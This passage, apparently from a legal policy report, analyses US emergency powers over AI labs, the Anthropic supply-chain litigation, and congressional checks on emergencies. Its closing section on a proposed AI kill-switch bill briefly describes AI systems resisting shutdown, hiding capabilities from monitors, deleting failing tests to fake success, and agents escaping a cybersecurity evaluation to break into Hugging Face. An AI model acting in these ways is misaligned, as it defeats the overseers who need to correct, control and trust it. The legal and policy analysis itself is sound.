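| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | Weakest | A takeover of a lab without meeting the conditions in the plant seizure laws |

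A takeover belongs in the weakest category because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse and attached conditions to the seizure powers that remain. A halt to training is harder to classify. The government would say that Congress has not addressed such a halt. The lab would reply that Congress has passed detailed laws on production, exports and foreign threats, and that a president who ignores their conditions is acting against its wishes. Even in the middle category, the president would need some constitutional power of his own, and Jackson rejected the idea that commanding the armed forces made him commander of the country's industry.

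A judge has to decide what a statute means before applying Jackson's categories. An order under the Defense Production Act to retrain Claude would fall in the category where presidential power is strongest if the Act covers products a company has never sold, and probably in the one where it is weakest if Congress deliberately left such products out.

The government would cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) in response to *Youngstown*. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant. To free the American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter agreed to end such lawsuits in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. He also canceled court orders that had held Iranian property as security for American creditors' claims.

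The Supreme Court upheld these measures. IEEPA plainly authorized Carter to cancel the creditors' hold on Iranian property. No statute specifically authorized suspending the lawsuits, but the Court noted that presidents had been settling claims against foreign countries since 1799, and it in effect treated Congress's long silence about the practice as permission.

That reasoning would help the government only a little against an AI lab. Presidents have been supervising frontier labs for about three years, which is too short to establish a settled practice. The Court also stressed that its decision was narrow, and in 2008 it declined to extend the reasoning beyond the settlement of foreign claims. *Dames & Moore* would be more useful in defending an order that canceled a lab's contract with a Chinese customer, because IEEPA expressly lets a president nullify dealings in foreign property.

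*Youngstown* claims can also fail because of how a company presents them. Anthropic argued that Donald Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its technology. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim in August 2026, although Anthropic won almost everything else. She cited a 1994 Supreme Court decision holding that a president who exceeds his statutory authority has not necessarily violated the Constitution.

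A company is therefore usually safer suing the officials who carry out the order. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside agency actions that are unlawful, poorly reasoned or procedurally defective. But Congress has exempted export control decisions from this review, so companies challenging them are left with constitutional claims and the argument that officials plainly exceeded their powers.

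### Why courts rarely question the emergency itself

In February 2019, after Congress gave him much less money for a border wall than he wanted, Trump declared a national emergency at the Mexican border. The declaration gave him access to the military construction power, which his administration used to redirect $3.6 billion.

Judge Trevor McFadden in Washington ruled in 2020 that courts could not decide whether conditions at the border amounted to an emergency. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define the term, so judges have no standard to apply. In California, Judge Haywood Gilliam looked instead at the statute that the declaration allowed the government to use. He ruled in December 2019 that the border wall did not meet the statute's requirements because it was neither "military construction" nor necessary to support the armed forces. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for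 the western states, agreed in October 2020.

A lab could use the same approach if a president declared an emergency over AI and used IEEPA to halt domestic training. The lab could accept that AI was dangerous and argue only that the order did not concern foreign property. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling, which also depended on the meaning of IEEPA, makes that approach more promising.

In July 2019 the Supreme Court let the government spend $2.5 billion on the border wall from a separate source that did not depend on the emergency, because the challengers probably had no right to sue over that money. An AI company named in an emergency order would easily have the right to sue. But even if the company won, the order could stay in effect while the government appealed. In the wall cases, courts paused the rulings against the government during the appeals, and by January 2021 the government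 had built more than 400 miles of barrier from various funds, mostly where older barriers had stood.

### Missing findings, skipped steps and retaliation

The litigation over Anthropic's supply-chain designations is the closest courts have come to judging an emergency order against a frontier lab. The government made both designations under procurement laws that let it exclude risky suppliers, not under emergency powers. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these laws, in September 2025.

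| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a supplier sues | An ordinary district court | The D.C. Circuit |
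| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost 2-1 on September 25 |

Lin ruled on the first designation, Trump's order to federal agencies, and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported that ban. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, because Congress was worried about hidden sabotage and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

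The findings were also inadequate. Hegseth had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives, either in his documents or in his six identical notices to congressional committees. A different order affecting an AI company would have a similar flaw if it rationed accelerators nationwide without the DPA's required finding that they are "scarce and critical".

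The Pentagon also broke its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, provided the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have told the Pentagon that this was technically impossible, but it had no chance to respond before the designation took effect. Lin ruled that denying Anthropic that chance violated due process.

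A real emergency would weaken that argument. Courts let the government act first and hear objections later when delay would be dangerous, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before a freeze. Officials responding to a cyberattack could make the same case for an order to a cloud company. A company can also win on procedure without getting the government's action reversed. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had given Hesai, a company it had labeled a Chinese military company, too little notice. It sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the label in place.

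Anthropic's retaliation claim depended on the government's motive. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The evidence of motive was unusually direct. In his public announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and in his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

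The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin noted that the government had also said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. On that theory, accepting the terms would not have removed the risk, so the refusal alone could not explain the designation.

Few companies will have evidence like this. Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in an accompanying document, because the order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate security purpose. A president who wanted to punish a lab could issue an order that mentioned only a shortage of computing capacity. The lab would then have to prove the motive from the order's timing or how the government treated the lab's competitors.

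Even Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the second designation separately. The law sends such cases to the D.C. Circuit and gives a company 60 days from the notice to file (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic sued on March 9 but did not receive the formal determination until March 19, according to its brief to the court (Anthropic 2026). A company may have to sue before it knows the government's full reasons.

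In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority read "manipulate" to mean controlling something skillfully, whatever the motive, so a supplier that can enforce limits on how the military uses its product could be a risk. The majority said the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

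The two courts reached different results partly because they were interpreting different laws. Anthropic fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary", and a contractual limit is easier to describe as manipulating a product than as subverting one. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government stressed these differences after Lin's ruling, telling the D.C. Circuit that the designations were distinct actions.

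The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. The majority said courts owe more deference to national security assessments. At the May hearing, Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin thought this uncertainty proved little, because it applied equally to every other AI supplier. Lin attributed the dispute to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority attributed it to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

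Henderson's reading of the statute is more convincing. She argued that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who work by deception, which fits a list that begins with sabotage. The majority has some support in the text, since the word "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list. But under the majority's reading, almost any supplier with a restrictive license could be a security risk. Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

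On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Lin's ruling may not be final either, since Axios expected the government to appeal it (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

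The government would need clearer authority for an emergency order under the DPA or IEEPA than it needed against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, because such an order commands a company to do something. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon was largely acting as a customer, and even Lin agreed that it may choose its suppliers. The government would still ask for the same deference on national security.

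### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. A company normally seeks that money afterward in the Court of Federal Claims, so a takings claim rarely stops an order.

The compensation the company can recover depends on whether the government used the property or only restricted it. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as rent for the plant. A lab could make the same argument if officials ran its data center for a year and the lab's customers moved to competitors.

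A lab that had to stop training would have a much weaker claim to compensation. In 1942 the government closed gold mines so that miners would move to more essential work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines or used them. Leaving 50,000 accelerators idle for 55 days, the time between Truman's seizure and the *Youngstown* ruling, would waste $132 million of computing, assuming each accelerator is worth $2 an hour. The lab might recover none of it.

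Customers who lose cloud capacity to an emergency order would probably recover nothing from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Court held that the government owed the customer no compensation because it had frustrated the contract but had not taken it.

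### What a late win is worth

A court can order the government to return a data center, but the owner will still have lost months of model training while its competitors continued. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages for that loss. If the order put a lab six months behind, its customers may have moved to a better model by the time the lab wins in court.

The government's actions affected Anthropic's business before a court ruled on them. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood. The government argued that the company's later growth showed its reputation had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because much of the growth came after her March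 injunction blocked the measures.

That early injunction probably helped Anthropic more than the final judgment five months later, but it did not win back the Pentagon's business. The military could still choose another supplier, and the second designation remained in force. A senior Pentagon official said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

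A company may do better in the first days by asking the court for a narrow order. A judge who won't stop the Navy from using a lab's accelerators during a war might still forbid officials to copy the weights stored on them, or require the government to return the machines on a fixed date unless it can justify keeping them.

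## How Congress can end an emergency, and how often it has

Congress can end an emergency and all the powers that depend on it. When a court strikes down an emergency order, the emergency continues, and the president can issue a different order under it. Congress has ended an emergency only once, in 2023, a month before the president had promised to end it.

### How Congress lost the power to act by majority

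Under the original National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution. Any member could bring one to the floor, according to the Niskanen Center's *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System*. A simple majority in each house could therefore take back the powers without the president's consent.

That design lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had agreed not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, but the House of Representatives overruled them by a vote of its own, as immigration law then allowed. The Court held this unconstitutional because a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, which has to pass both houses and go to the president. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a ruling against a veto by both houses, so Congress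 could not defend concurrent resolutions by arguing that *Chadha* applied only to vetoes by a single house.

In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, rather than a concurrent resolution, to end an emergency. Because a president can veto a joint resolution, the change greatly increased the number of votes Congress needs to end an emergency the president wants to keep. A guide to these procedures written for Congress quotes Senator Charles Mathias, who had helped lead the 1970s inquiry into emergency powers and mistakenly argued that a president and Congress who disagreed would reach "the same point of impasse" with either type of resolution.

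| At full attendance | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, enough under the 1976 design | 218 | 51 |
| Two thirds, needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Votes that uphold a veto | 146 | 34 |

A veto stands if either house upholds it, so a president needs only 34 loyal senators to keep an emergency going.

The difference decided the outcome in March 2019, when both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Under the 1976 design, the emergency would have ended that month. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution and later used the emergency to pay for part of the border wall. But Congress never used the concurrent resolution while it was available. No member introduced a resolution of either type to end an emergency until 2005, so the old design might have made little difference before then.

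### Concurrent resolutions that are still in the law

Section 706 of the Communications Act still lets Congress end the president's powers over wire communications by concurrent resolution, but a court would probably strike down that provision under *Chadha*. A lawyer for Congress could argue that section 706 differs from the law in *Chadha* because Congress granted the power only until a date it would choose later. But the immigration law in *Chadha* also made the officials' power conditional on a later vote, and the Court still struck down the veto.

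Congress would then have to pass an ordinary law, without the fast-track procedure it has for national emergencies. That procedure covers emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, which may not include a proclaimed threat of war. Opponents could therefore keep the bill in committee or filibuster it, which means prolonging debate until 60 senators vote to end it.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president can keep property frozen after an emergency ends if he finds this necessary because of claims involving the foreign country or its citizens (50 U.S.C. 1706). The section lets Congress forbid this in the concurrent resolution that ends the emergency. But Congress now ends emergencies by joint resolution, so it would have to put the prohibition there.

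All the resolutions to end an emergency through early 2025 used the same single sentence, which ends the emergency and contains nothing else. The 2026 resolution on Canada, as printed in the Congressional Record, used it too. If the president had frozen a Chinese company's AI accelerators in Virginia, that sentence might not release them.

A vote in June 2026 suggests how a president would treat a resolution without legal force. Both houses directed Trump to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first such directive both houses had approved since the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The White House said the vote had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Because the White House also argued that the fighting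 had ended with a ceasefire in April, the vote was not a clear test of whether Trump would defy Congress.

### The fast track

A majority party's leaders can't keep a joint resolution to end a national emergency from a vote as easily as they can an ordinary bill. Any member can introduce one. The committee that receives it has 15 calendar days to report it to the full chamber. If a House committee does nothing, any representative can ask the House to take the resolution back, and the House decides by majority after 20 minutes of debate. In the Senate, the resolution leaves the committee automatically. The full chamber must then vote within three calendar days, so opponents can't filibuster. The other chamber follows the same steps.

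Suppose the president signs an emergency order over AI-enabled cyberattacks on March 1, 2027, and a representative introduces a resolution the next day. If both committees use all their time, the schedule would look like this:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The House committee's time runs out | March 17 |
| The House votes | March 20 |
| The Senate committee's time runs out | April 4 |
| The Senate votes | April 7 |
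| The president signs or vetoes | About April 19 |
| Congress votes on overriding a veto | No deadline |

Congress can move faster. In February 2019 the House passed the border resolution four days after a member introduced it. But if the order cut off a lab's foreign customers on March 15, even a successful resolution would probably come too late to save many of the contracts. The fast track also doesn't cover a vote to override a veto, so opponents can filibuster it.

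The Senate seems to guarantee only one fast-track vote in each six-month period, counted from the day the president declared the emergency. The guide for the U.S. Congress infers this from the COVID-19 resolution of 2023, which stayed in committee for nearly two months, apparently because the Senate had already voted on the subject in the same six-month period. Supporters who lose a close vote may have to wait months for another.

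### How the House stops the clock

The House can avoid the 15-day deadline by declaring that days do not count toward it. In March 2025 Republicans passed a rule under which each day "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of the National Emergencies Act, as Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) reports. The rule stopped members from forcing a vote to end the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

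In April House Republicans did the same for his global tariffs. In September they passed another rule that would have run until March 31, 2026. Six Republicans initially voted against it, enough to defeat it, but party leaders held the vote open until three switched, according to The Washington Times (2025). The House later changed the end date to January 31, 2026. The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* objects that leaders put these provisions into rules for unrelated bills that had to pass, so members never voted on them separately.

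Democrats had used similar tactics. In June 2021, under President Joe Biden, they switched off the fast track for Representative Paul Gosar's resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House then switched off the fast track for any resolution on that emergency.

These maneuvers are probably lawful. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, and the National Emergencies Act lets either house change the deadlines by a recorded vote. A company that sued to force a vote on an emergency over AI would therefore have little hope of winning.

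The tactic stopped working in February 2026. Republican leaders proposed a rule under which days through July 31 would not count as calendar days for the tariff emergencies, but three Republicans joined every Democrat to defeat it 217-214, according to The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump's Tariff Power* (2026). One of the three, Kevin Kiley, complained in the Congressional Record that leaders wanted members to "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day".

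The next day, February 11, the House voted to end the Canadian emergency. Representative Gregory Meeks had introduced the resolution 342 days earlier, on March 6, 2025. Under the fast track, the vote should have taken place within 18 days.

### Every serious attempt

The table lists the resolutions to end a national emergency that received a vote or other action on the floor. The figures show votes for and against.

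| Date | Emergency | House | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Wage rules after Hurricane Katrina | Set aside without a recorded vote | No vote | George W. Bush had already reversed the policy |
| February-March 2019 | Mexican border | 245-182 | 59-41 | Vetoed. The House failed to override, 248-181 |
| September-October 2019 | Mexican border | 236-174 | 54-41 | Vetoed. The Senate failed to override, 53-36 |
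| March 2022 | COVID-19 | No vote | 48-47 | Died in the House |
| November 2022 | COVID-19 | No vote | 62-36 | Died in the House |
| February-April 2023 | COVID-19 | 229-197 | 68-23 | Signed on April 10 as Public Law 118-3 |
| July 2023 | Five sanctions programs (Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen, Syria) | 26 to 30 votes in favor of each | No vote | Rejected |
| February 2025 | Energy | No vote | 47-52 | Rejected |
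| April 2, 2025 | Tariffs on Canada | No vote | 51-48 | Blocked in the House |
| April 30, 2025 | Global tariffs | No vote | 49-49 | Failed on a tie |
| October 8, 2025 | Energy | No vote | 47-51 | Rejected |
| October 28, 2025 | Tariffs on Brazil | No vote | 52-48 | Blocked in the House |
| October 29, 2025 | Tariffs on Canada | No vote | 50-46 | Blocked in the House |
| October 30, 2025 | Global tariffs | No vote | 51-47 | Blocked in the House |
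| February 11, 2026 | Tariffs on Canada | 219-211 | No vote | Sent to a Senate committee |

The 2023 law on COVID-19 is still the only one of these resolutions to be enacted. Biden initially opposed it, and the 68-23 vote in the Senate explains his decision to sign it better than its support in the House, which was the reason Kiley gave in remarks to the House. The 229 votes there were far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Biden also had little left to defend, because his administration had announced in January that it would end the emergency on May 11. Congress brought that date forward by only 31 days.

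The 2005 attempt may have achieved more without becoming law. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution on October 20 to end Bush's emergency over wage rules, and Bush reversed himself on November 3, the day before the committee's 15 days ran out. Some members of his party had also urged him to back down, so the approaching vote was probably only one of his reasons. Still, the episode suggests a forced vote can be useful if it would divide the president's party.

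Most Republican senators sided with the president on the tariffs. In each of the three Senate votes in October 2025, the same four Republicans joined the Democrats: Susan Collins, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul. The highest total, 52 votes on Brazil, was 15 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. The April resolution on global tariffs failed on a tie, partly because McConnell and a Democratic supporter, Sheldon Whitehouse, were absent. A vote on whether to reconsider it also tied, and Vice President JD Vance broke that tie to block reconsideration, according to CNN's *Vice President Vance casts tie-breaking Senate vote to kill bipartisan effort*.

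The House and the Senate have each voted to end the Canadian emergency, but on different resolutions, so none has reached Trump. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs nine days after the House vote, which left the Senate little reason to hurry. The House resolution is still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to the legislative tracker PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 72 (119th) Bill Overview*. Meeks also introduced resolutions on the Brazilian and global tariffs, and neither seems to have reached the House floor.

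A veto would probably have stopped the Canadian resolution anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* puts the chance of an override "between zero and nil". It notes that Trump vetoed two domestic bills that had passed with more than two thirds of the vote, and that the House failed to override either veto in January 2026 because many Republicans switched sides. The first vote on a measure can therefore overstate the support for an override.

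Mann (2026) points out in *Can a Democratic Congress Limit Trump's Tariffs?* that even after the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats lack the two thirds needed to override a veto. A Democratic majority in the House could refuse to suspend the deadline for votes on ending an emergency, so Trump would probably face more votes, but he could veto whatever passed.

Support in Congress for ending an emergency over AI would depend heavily on whom the emergency targets. The five sanctions resolutions in 2023 each got no more than 30 votes, so a resolution to end an emergency against Chinese AI labs would probably fail badly too. An emergency against American labs would divide Congress more evenly, as the tariffs did. But a lab would need many supporters in the president's own party, who would risk his anger to protect a single company.

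Even if the president vetoed a resolution that both houses had passed, a lab could cite the votes in court as evidence that Congress opposed his actions, which would weaken his position under Justice Jackson's categories. The government would reply that a vetoed resolution is not law, and it could cite failed resolutions, such as those on energy, as a sign that Congress accepts an emergency. Votes are weak evidence for either side, because members vote for many reasons and the resolutions address only whether the emergency should end.

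### Six-month reviews that rarely happen

Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that having to consider a vote on each emergency every six months would force Congress to "come to grips periodically" with emergencies. About 50 emergencies are now in force, so each house should consider such a vote about 100 times a year.

Congress has mostly ignored this duty. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice to review the Iran emergency and decided not to propose ending it. Its chairman was Frank Church, who had co-chaired the inquiry that led to the Act. The guide for the U.S. Congress found no public record of another such meeting until 2005. The Iran emergency has passed 94 six-month deadlines. Obama's 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, which a president might use against misuse of AI, has passed 23, and neither house appears to have voted on ending it.

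Congress now treats the six-month rule as allowing a vote rather than requiring one, which is hard to reconcile with the word "shall" in the Act. The Act sets no penalty for missing a review, and the emergency continues anyway. As a result, an emergency with few critics in Congress may never be reviewed.

Compliance with the spending-report requirement is harder to judge. For sanctions emergencies, the Treasury Department regularly sends Congress six-month reports that cover IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act. In the 1990s, these reports typically gave a single estimate of the government's costs, which were mostly staff salaries. There seems to be no public count of how often presidents have filed reports on other emergencies, or of how late those reports were. Congress could ask for that information at any time.

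### Letting the Defense Production Act expire

If Congress ended every national emergency, the Pentagon could still place a rated order for cloud capacity, because that power comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA) and doesn't require a national emergency. The DPA expires unless Congress renews it. A majority of either house can therefore let the power lapse by refusing to renew it, as can 41 senators by filibustering the bill, and the president can't prevent this with a veto.

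According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, and the act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole Gulf War. The second lasted about six weeks in October and November 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress does not appear to have intended either lapse to restrain a president.

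During the first lapse, George H. W. Bush worked around the expired power by turning to the older plant seizure laws. Those laws would be a weaker substitute today if a president wanted to give an order to a cloud provider, because they do not mention services.

Four provisions of the DPA never expire.

| Section of Title 50 | What it does | What it would mean for an AI company during a lapse |
|---|---|---|
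| 4514 | Bars wage and price controls under the DPA unless Congress authorizes them | Officials could not use the DPA to cap the price of computing time |
| 4557 | Protects companies from damages for obeying orders | A provider could still defend itself against customers it had displaced |
| 4558 | Allows approved agreements among competitors | Labs could still agree to share safety findings |
| 4565 | Allows reviews of foreign investment | The president could still block a foreign purchase of a lab |

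The legal status of orders placed before a lapse is less certain. Suppose a provider accepts a rated order on December 10 for computing time in January, and the DPA lapses in between. The DPA preserves contracts made before it expires, so the provider would still owe the Pentagon the computing time. But displaced customers could argue that the order no longer has priority over their own contracts.

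The extensions have become much shorter. Renewals in 2014 and 2018 each lasted five years or more. After the 2025 lapse, Congress extended the DPA to January 30, 2026, then to September 30, and then to December 11. The section with the latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), only replaces one date with another. Congress does not appear to have passed a further extension.

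Frequent deadlines should give Congress more chances to set conditions, but it has put recent DPA extensions into bills that members could hardly vote against. The latest was part of the law that kept the government open, which passed the Senate 90-6 and the House 370-48, according to Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. The Congressional Record shows that the bill began as an extension of trade benefits for African countries. The House took it up under a procedure that allows no floor amendments, so members could not use one to propose limits on the DPA's use against AI companies.

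The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which AI labs may need, expires on the same day. It gives companies an antitrust exemption when they share information about cyberattacks. If Congress let both acts lapse, labs would lose that exemption and the government would lose its power to place new rated orders. The labs could still use the DPA's slower process for approving agreements.

### Which checks have taken power from a president

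The one successful resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency a month early. The only other two to reach a president concerned the Mexican border. He vetoed both and kept the same powers, and Congress has never ended an emergency over a veto. Fast-track votes have still made members take a public position, and in 2005 one may have helped change a president's mind.

Expiry dates have limited emergency powers more than votes in Congress to end emergencies have. The government's main power to place new compulsory orders with private companies expired in 1990 and again in 2025, and no president could veto that. But both lapses happened because Congress didn't finish renewing the power in time, and Congress later restored it each time.

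The Supreme Court's tariff ruling deliberately limited a president more than any vote in Congress has. It permanently removed a power that Trump was using and wanted to keep. The ruling forced him to use narrower powers but did not end his tariff policy. The same day, he replaced the tariffs with a 10% global tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem* (2026). By November he was using another section of the trade laws, Mann reports.

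Congress also controls the government's money, which limits some orders much more than others. Closing a data center's network connection costs the government almost nothing, but it has to pay for computing time. The funding law that runs to December 11 bars the Pentagon from using its money to start projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. A rated order for an entirely new AI program could therefore satisfy the DPA and still break the funding law. That law exempts up to $2.85 billion for national security systems, which include classified computer networks, so the Pentagon might still be able to pay.

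An AI company that fears a DPA order would do better to target the renewal bill than a resolution to end an emergency. Its allies would need 41 senators to hold up the bill until it included a limit, such as a ban on orders to retrain a model, but 67 to override a veto of the resolution. However, those 41 senators would also be holding up orders for missiles and disaster supplies, and they would risk a government shutdown if the renewal were again part of a funding bill.

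## Limits proposed for emergency powers over AI

Senators who held up a renewal of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to demand a limit could model that limit on several bills in Congress or on two foreign laws. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, but members can reintroduce them.

H.R. 7688, the House's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), is the proposal furthest along and would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41-0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports that the House voted 216-212 in July for a defense bill that would also renew the DPA through 2031. The final text of that bill, the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization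 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Readers relying on H.R. 7688 would need to check whether that text includes its provisions.

### The trigger

H.R. 7688 would let the president use certain Title I powers only to address a declared national emergency, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The bill puts this condition in section 101(b), which deals only with control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on Title I in general. In section 101(a), the basis for rated orders, the bill would change "necessary or appropriate" for national defense to "necessary". On that wording, the Navy could still place a rated order for 30,000 accelerators without an emergency. Officials would need an emergency only for actions such as dividing all new accelerators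 among hospitals, banks and labs.

A drafter could extend the condition to every Title I order by moving it to section 101(a), but this would restrain a president less than it seems, because he can declare an emergency with a signature or use one already in force. The 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, for example, would probably support an order for cloud computing time to patch power plant software. The Pentagon also uses rated orders for routine purchases, so presidents would probably keep one broad emergency in force permanently to support those orders.

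The condition would matter more for unusual orders. Donald Trump would have had to connect an order making Anthropic drop its contract terms in February to an existing emergency, or declare a new one over a contract dispute. The words "used to address" would also help a company in court, because judges who won't review a declaration may still decide whether an order fits the statute. A narrower rule would probably work better. It could leave routine priority orders alone but require a declared emergency before officials ration capacity or demand a product that a company has never sold.

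The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, relies on an event instead of a declaration. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a company to shut down an AI system after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

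- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

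Only the second requires harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so on a literal reading the secretary could act against almost any frontier model. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text does not include that condition.

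The trigger may also be too narrow, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the break-in. The government would reply that the agents had left the test environment, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". Congress could resolve this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

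The secretary would also have to wait for an incident, whereas Dario Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the government be able to block risky training before it causes harm. The evidence would come from mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the labs. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

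Amodei's proposal would fill a gap, since no current statute clearly lets officials stop a training run because it is dangerous. But officials can manipulate a forecast of danger more easily than a count of deaths. A power to act on forecasts would therefore need evidence from evaluators whom the president can't dismiss.

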